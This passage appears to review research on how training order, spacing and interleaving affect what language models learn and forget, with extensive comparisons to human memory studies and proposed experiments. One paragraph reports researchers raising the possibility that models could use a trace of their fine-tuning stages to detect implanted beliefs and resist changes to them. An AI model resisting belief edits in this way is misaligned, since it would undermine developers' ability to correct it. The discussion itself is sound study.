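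Zucchet and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on biographies of new people. In the first few hundred steps, the models lost much of their knowledge of the original people and learned almost nothing about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies reduced the lasting loss but did not prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns stayed stable, so the researchers attribute the loss to changes in the feed-forward layers, which stored the facts.

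As soon as the models learned facts about some people, they began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in their training data. A model that has learned who makes many chatbots might similarly give a confident wrong answer about its own maker before it has trained on any text about itself.

### Orders that repeat

In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on documents in a fixed, repeating order. A model's performance on a document worsened as it trained on the others, then began to recover shortly before the model saw that document again. This happened even though no two documents appeared in the same context, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

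The recovery means that training on the documents just before a given one moved the weights back towards a state that fit that document. The weights had therefore come to reflect the order of the documents, which no single document contained.

LeDoux found a more extreme effect of a fixed order in the toy network learning modular arithmetic. Its training set covered 0.3% of the possible inputs. With a new shuffle every epoch, the network got 0.30% of the test questions right after 5,000 epochs. With either of two fixed orders, one of them a random shuffle reused every epoch, it got 99.5% right in under 700 epochs. Another fixed order, designed to interfere with learning, prevented it.

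Both effects require the same order to recur many times, but pretraining uses most text only once or twice. They are more likely to matter in fine-tuning, where a developer might repeat a small set of documents about an assistant many times without reshuffling them.

### A trace of when the model learned something

A network can also retain a trace of training order when the stages don't repeat in a cycle. In *Fresh in memory*, researchers gave 16,000 famous people random aliases, divided them into six groups, and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on questions about each group in turn. When they then asked a new type of question about the aliases, the model's activations for the six groups lay along a line in the order of training.

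A linear classifier, or probe, could distinguish the first group from the last with about 90% accuracy, but neighbouring groups were harder to separate, especially early ones. Four fine-tuning runs with different aliases produced nearly parallel lines, so the direction may already have existed in the pretrained model.

The direction mostly tracks how recently the model trained on an alias. When the researchers trained the model on an earlier group again, that group moved to the most recent end. But tripling the number of passes through a group also moved it toward that end. And after 30 further passes through all six groups mixed together, a probe could still tell the first group from the last about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although the model had seen both equally recently.

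To test whether confidence or activation size could explain the trace, the researchers discarded examples until an early and a late group matched on six activation statistics, including size. Separately, they matched the groups on seven output statistics, including measures of confidence. At most token positions, probes trained on the matched examples did about as well as probes trained on random samples of the same size. Probe accuracy stayed at 50% if the groups had been mixed from the start or the model had not been fine-tuned.

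The trace also appeared in Qwen 2.5 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. A single pass through five times as many different examples gave the same probe accuracy, so the trace didn't depend on repeating the same sentences.

In a simpler, two-stage version of the experiment, the researchers trained the model to report which stage an alias came from by answering "A" or "B", and it was right about 80% of the time. The model can therefore use the trace in its own computation, but the experiment gives no evidence that a model does so without such training.

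Another version of the experiment more closely resembles a model learning about itself. The researchers put every person in both stages but used different questions in each, such as a birth date in one and an occupation in the other. Probes could identify the stage of a particular question only about 60% of the time, and the signal vanished after mixed training. The trace indicates when the model learned a name much more reliably than when it learned a particular statement about that name. Text about an assistant may appear under one name at every stage, so the trace might do little to help the model tell its current policies from its old ones.

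It might be more useful for spotting a set of new names that were introduced together, as they could be in synthetic documents. The researchers suggest that a model that recognised one belief as implanted might be able to find others from the same stage, and raise the possibility that models could use such information to resist changes to their beliefs.

A model may prefer recent facts only because later training overwrote earlier ones, so this preference alone wouldn't show that it uses the trace unprompted. To test for that, researchers could first teach a model that Pangolin keeps conversations for 30 days, and later that it keeps them for 90. They would then repeat the older documents until the model assigned both figures equal probability in ordinary text. If it still answered 90 days when asked for the current policy, and stopped favouring that answer when they removed the recency direction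 from its activations, it would be using what it retained about its training history.

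## What human learning schedules show

Psychologists have studied the timing of learning since the late 1800s. In some experiments that closely resemble the work on two-hop questions, people learn one fact, then another that shares a term with it, and researchers test whether they connect the two. Participants in these studies learned trivia, categories and pairs of invented objects, so the results concern memory and inference in general, not what people or models infer about themselves. A few experiments have given people and neural networks the same task.

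### Spacing, interleaving and order

Two schedules can differ in the time between repetitions (spacing), in whether topics alternate (interleaving) and in which topic comes first (order). Suppose someone studies topics A and B three times each, and a dash marks a rest:

| Schedule | What differs from the first row |
|---|---|
| A A A B B B | |
| A – A – A – B – B – B | Spacing |
| B B B A A A | Order |
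| A B A B A B | Interleaving and spacing |

Alternating two topics also puts more time between repetitions of each, so an experiment that compares only the first and last rows can't separate the effect of alternating from the effect of spacing.

**Spacing** has the most consistent evidence. *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006) analysed 271 comparisons between study in one unbroken stretch (massed) and the same amount of study with a break (spaced). People recalled 47.3% of the material after spaced study and 36.7% after massed study. Only 12 of the comparisons showed no benefit from spacing. However, the analysis counted even a one-second break as spacing. Two copies of a document in different training batches are already spaced by this standard, so for language models the more useful question is how long the gap should be.

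Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, tested the length of the gap between learning and review with 1,354 people. Participants studied 32 obscure facts, such as that Norway eats the most spicy Mexican food in Europe, until they had answered every question correctly once. After a gap of between a few minutes and 105 days, everyone went through the whole list twice more. Fixing the amount of review was important because some earlier studies had retrained people until they were perfect again, which gave those with longer gaps more practice because they had forgotten more.

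| Time from review to test | Estimated best gap before review | Gain in recall over no gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3 days | 10% |
| 35 days | 8 days | 59% |
| 70 days | 12 days | 111% |
| 350 days | 27 days | 77% |

The researchers fitted a formula to these results:

recall = A / (bt + 1)ᴿ

Here t is the time from review to test, b is a constant, A is recall immediately after the review, and R controls how fast people forget. Both A and R depend on the gap. With the fitted values, A is 1 and R is about 2.1 when there is no gap. A gap of a month lowers A to 0.90 but roughly halves R, to 1.0. With a gap of 105 days, A falls to 0.80 and R rises slightly to 1.1. A longer gap therefore makes people remember slightly less at first, but up to a point it also slows their forgetting.

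**Interleaving** usually helps too, but less reliably. A meta-analysis by Brunmair and Richter, summarised in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, found a medium-sized advantage over blocked study for most materials. According to *The Underappreciated Benefits of Interleaving for Category Learning* (2023), alternating between categories draws attention to their differences, which helps people tell similar bird species apart. Blocking draws attention to what members of a category have in common.

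The better schedule can also depend on what the learner is trying to do. In two experiments in *Whether Interleaving or Blocking Is More Effective for Long-Term Learning* (2025), people told to memorise the material scored 22 and 9 percentage points higher after interleaved study than after blocked study, while people told to look for a rule did better after blocked study, by 14 and 31 points.

Order matters most when one lesson builds on another. In *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (2023), people had to work out from examples how one object changed another. The rule multiplied a quantity by the object's number of stripes and then subtracted its number of spots. One group first saw examples that taught the multiplication, then examples that added the subtraction. A second group saw the same examples with the phases reversed. The first group's predictions for new objects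 matched the rule 44.7% of the time, compared with 22.6% for the second. The researchers note that no answer was strictly wrong, because the new objects went beyond anything in the examples. Still, the first group already had something it could use to interpret the second set of examples. In this way, the result resembles the advantage of training a model on facts before their consequences.

The timing of a block can matter as well. *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* (2024) describes an experiment in which people learned two hidden patterns that generated short stories. They learned best when they saw a block of stories from each pattern at the start, followed by a mixture. They did worse when the two blocks came in the middle or near the end. A second group of participants showed the same advantage for early blocks. Recency can't explain this advantage, because it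 would have favoured the late blocks.

### Connecting two pairs of objects

In an associative inference task, people study object A with object B, and object B with object C. They then have to work out that A and C are related without having seen the two together. Object B plays the same role as the bridge entity in a two-hop question.

People can connect A with C in two ways. When they study B with C, B might remind them of A, so that they store all three together. Or they might store the two pairs separately and connect them only when the test requires it. The same two possibilities exist for out-of-context reasoning. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these possibilities, so psychologists also use brain scans and response times.

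Schlichting, Mumford and Preston (2015), in *Learning-related representational changes reveal dissociable integration and separation signatures in the hippocampus*, taught 26 people 12 triads of invented objects (A, B and C), showing each AB and BC pair 12 times. For half the triads, the AB pairs came before any BC pairs. For the other half, the AB and BC pairs alternated. The participants did not know they would later have to connect A with C. In the test, they saw C and had to choose between A and an object from another triad. They were right 90% of the time, and the schedule made no significant difference.

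The schedule did affect brain activity. The researchers scanned people as they looked at single objects, before and after the study phase. They called it integration if A and C produced more similar activity afterwards, relative to objects from different triads, and separation if the activity became less similar. The front of the hippocampus, a region important for forming memories, showed integration after blocked study and separation after alternating study. The back showed separation after both schedules, and part of the prefrontal cortex showed integration after both.

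The researchers suggest that people in the blocked condition knew AB well by the time they began learning BC, so B was more likely to remind them of A. In the alternating condition, the memory of AB was more recent but weaker. This fits the sequence view. But people made the inference equally well under both schedules, so it didn't require integration at the front of the hippocampus. The test may also have been too easy to show any benefit.

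In *Interleaving facilitates the rapid formation of distributed representations*, Zhou, Tandoc and colleagues (2020) expected alternating study to be better for integration because neural networks need to see related items in alternation, or later blocks tend to overwrite earlier ones. They ran two experiments using similar triads, with 26 and 54 people after exclusions, and added a test of speed in which people had to say quickly whether two objects had appeared as a pair. For A and C the correct answer is no, but someone who has linked them should hesitate.

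In both experiments, people took longer to reject A and C after alternating study than after blocked study. When they had time to work out which objects were related, the schedule did not significantly affect their accuracy. In the first experiment, accuracy was 85% after alternating study and 79% after blocked study, and in the second it was 85% and 81%.

A third experiment made the pairs harder to notice by showing objects one at a time in a continuous stream, where the only sign of a pair was that two objects often appeared one after the other. People connected A with C 61% of the time after alternating study and 47% after blocked study, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised the original pairs about equally well under both schedules, so the schedule seems to have affected how well they connected the pairs rather than how well they learned them. However, the analysis included only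 43 of the 104 participants, because the others did too poorly on the pairs or missed too many responses.

In both studies, people could connect clearly presented pairs after either schedule, but the findings conflict on which schedule leads people to store A and C together. Neither measure settles the question. Schlichting and colleagues acknowledge that A and C might produce similar activity only because both bring the same memory of B to mind. Likewise, people may have hesitated over A and C because they quickly retrieved B during the test, rather than because they had linked A and C while studying.

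The effect of a schedule may also depend on the learner. In *Sparse distributed memory constraints drive representational change*, Zhou, Noh and colleagues (2025) describe the findings on schedules as inconsistent and suggest that differences in memory capacity partly explain why. In their simulated networks, blocked training produced more integration than interleaved training when capacity was low, and less when it was high.

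*Hippocampal and medial prefrontal cortices encode structural task representations* (2022) compared mixed training with training in which each lesson built on the last. Brain activity reflected the overall structure after both schedules, although the researchers had expected the ordered lessons to help people link items while studying and the mixed lessons to make them work out the links at the test. Even people who performed at chance on the inference test showed this activity, so people, like networks, can represent a structure without being able to use it.

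### People and networks on the same task

*Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues, 2018) found that blocked training helped people but badly harmed standard networks. About 200 people learned by trial and error which trees would grow in two gardens. Growth depended on how leafy a tree was in one garden and how branchy it was in the other. The blocked group did 200 trials in the first garden and then 200 in the second, while another group switched between gardens at random.

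In the final test, the gardens alternated at random. People who had trained in blocks did better than those who had practised switching, even though the test matched the other group's training. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) reports average accuracies of 91.8% after blocked training and 87.6% after random switching. A standard image-recognition network learned both rules almost perfectly when the gardens were mixed. When they came in blocks, its accuracy fell to chance after each switch because the new rule overwrote the old one.

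Prior knowledge reduced this difference. The researchers gave another network an image encoder that had already learned to represent trees by their leafiness and branchiness, without learning any planting rules. The network still forgot the first garden's rule, but less completely. People who already judged how similar trees were by those two features also gained the most from blocked training. A language model learning about a new assistant has a lot of prior knowledge, so it may forget more like the network with the pretrained encoder.

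People do well on the tree task by keeping two rules apart, but a model has to join facts to connect Pangolin with its maker's policies, so a schedule that helps with one might hurt the other. In *Curriculum Learning in Humans and Neural Networks* (2026), people and networks had to combine two features to answer correctly, and both did poorly with a blocked order and better when the examples went from easy to hard.

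*Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (2025) also suggests that people and networks do not learn in fundamentally different ways. A network learns a second task faster when the task is similar to the first, because it adapts what it already has, but it also forgets more of the first task than it would if the two were different. The study found a similar pattern in people. If language models behave this way, one that knows about an old version of Pangolin should learn about a new version quickly, but at greater risk of losing what it knew about the old one.

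*Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization* (Dekker, Otto and Summerfield, 2022) tested whether the order of examples helps people combine what they have learned. Each of 25 cues had one of five colours and one of five shapes. In the simplest version, colour determined horizontal position and shape determined vertical position, or the reverse. People trained on nine cues (one colour in every shape and one shape in every colour) and then had to place the other 16. The blocked schedule kept either colour or shape fixed for several trials at a time, while the interleaved schedule mixed the same nine cues at random. Both groups saw each cue equally often, so the comparison was data-matched.

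| Learners | Could place new cues after blocked training | Could place new cues after interleaved training |
|---|---|---|
| People | 47 of 58 | 36 of 60 |
| Standard networks | 1 of 58 | 0 of 60 |
| Networks with learned gates | 47 of 58 | 45 of 60 |

The gated networks opened a connection between an input and an output if the two kept changing together. When only colour changed between trials, the network could detect which aspect of the position colour controlled. These networks had a higher average test score after blocked training, although the number that succeeded did not differ significantly. The standard networks learned the nine training cues but almost never placed the others correctly under either schedule, so blocked examples help only a learner that can use them. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (2023) used a similar gate to model the tree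 task. It reproduced the human difficulty with random switching by letting information about the previous garden carry over into the next trial.

### Learning from context and learning from weight changes

Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, found that one network could benefit from both blocking and interleaving, as people do. They based their first experiment on a study of people learning categories of shapes. People did better with blocked examples when a simple rule separated the categories (by 0.47 standard deviations) and better with interleaved examples when there was no such rule (by 0.33).

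A network that could learn only by changing its weights did better with interleaved examples in both cases. The researchers then trained a network on many small category tasks that had simple rules and blocked examples. This network could then learn a new task from 32 examples in its context without changing its weights, and did better when those examples came in blocks. When the researchers also let it change its weights, it showed both human effects. It solved tasks with simple rules mainly from context but made more errors on the other tasks, and these errors led to larger weight changes.

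The network learned better from blocked examples because its training tasks had used them, so the experiment doesn't establish why people do. But existing large language models also did better with blocked examples when the researchers prompted them with a version of the task that used coloured cues. So models show the human-like effect of order when they learn from context, but still learn better from mixed examples when ordinary training changes their weights.

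Learning from context has the same drawback as attention across packed documents, because a network stores less in its weights when it can predict more from its context. Russin and colleagues link this trade-off to evidence that people also remember less of what they can quickly work out in working memory.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The brain may not learn material in the order a person studies it. According to an influential theory, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and later replays them among older memories, which lets the slower-learning cortex integrate them without losing older knowledge. Someone who studies in blocks may therefore still learn partly from a mixture of old and new material. A network learns only from the text in its training schedule, although developers can imitate replay by mixing in older documents.

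Some of this replay happens during sleep. In four experiments reported in *Prior knowledge scaffolds acquisition of new memories but only sleep supports integration*, people used what they knew about a category to learn new examples quickly. But they didn't integrate the new examples with the old within a single session, and their memories mainly reflected the phase in which they had learned each one. This resembles the trace that models retain of their fine-tuning stages. The researchers conclude that integration requires sleep. A network's weights don't change between training steps, so a pause in training couldn't have the same effect.

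Sleep can't explain everything, since people connected A with C soon after studying the pairs. Instructions to make up stories about the objects in each pair may have helped them. A person who sees B with C can stop to remember A and imagine a story about all three, but a network training on a document about B and C can't refer back in this way to a document about A in a different sequence.

The objects also differ from written facts because the two in each pair swapped positions at random, so people could learn the link in both directions. A network trained on such pairs would have to predict B from A and also from C, which would tend to make its representations of A and C more similar. Sentences usually have a direction, so learning whom Russ married and where Hay was born wouldn't have this effect.

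The human test was also easier than a two-hop question. People only had to sense that two objects belonged together and choose one of two options. A model could pass such a test by direct association alone.

The schedule alone probably can't explain why people succeed where models fail. People connected clearly presented pairs under both schedules, but models failed to combine two new facts from separate documents even when they learned the facts in stages.

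### Hypotheses to test in language models

Some findings from human studies don't transfer to neural networks. In people, the best gap before a review was between 8% and 43% of the time until the test. This range has no obvious equivalent in training steps, because people forget as the days pass and a network forgets only when it trains on something else. The tree experiment showed that the benefit of learning two rules in blocks doesn't carry over to ordinary weight changes either.

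Researchers could test whether spacing slows forgetting in a network. They would show a model each of many invented facts twice, 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 steps apart, then measure its recall after different amounts of unrelated training, keeping the learning rate constant. If models resemble people in this respect, the best gap should be longer when the test comes later. If spacing has no effect on the rate of forgetting, the shortest gap should be best at every delay. The answer would help a developer decide whether to spread documents about an assistant across a training run or put them close together.

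A second experiment could test which schedule helps a model connect two new facts. One model would alternate between documents naming the makers of invented chatbots and documents describing the makers' policies. Two others would train on the same documents in blocks, one starting with the makers' names and the other with their policies. Each document would state its facts in both directions, to avoid the reversal curse, and would have its own training sequence. Every model would then get the same amount of unrelated training before the researchers asked it about the chatbots' policies, sometimes requiring an immediate answer and sometimes allowing written reasoning.

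If models are like the people tested by Zhou and colleagues, alternation should mainly improve immediate answers. If a well-established first fact matters more, as Schlichting and colleagues suggest, the model that learned each chatbot's maker first should do best. To extend the test to self-inference, the researchers could tell each model in its prompt that it is one of the chatbots and ask about its own policies.

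The work on context suggests a third experiment, using examples of how several chatbots behave. Each training sequence would contain examples from one chatbot in the first run and from several in the second, with cross-document attention on in both. The first model should predict the later examples in each sequence better, because the earlier ones show how that chatbot behaves. But if Russin and colleagues are right about the trade-off, it should store less in its weights. When a later prompt gives only a chatbot's name, the first model should be worse at reproducing that chatbot's behaviour, even though its training loss was lower.
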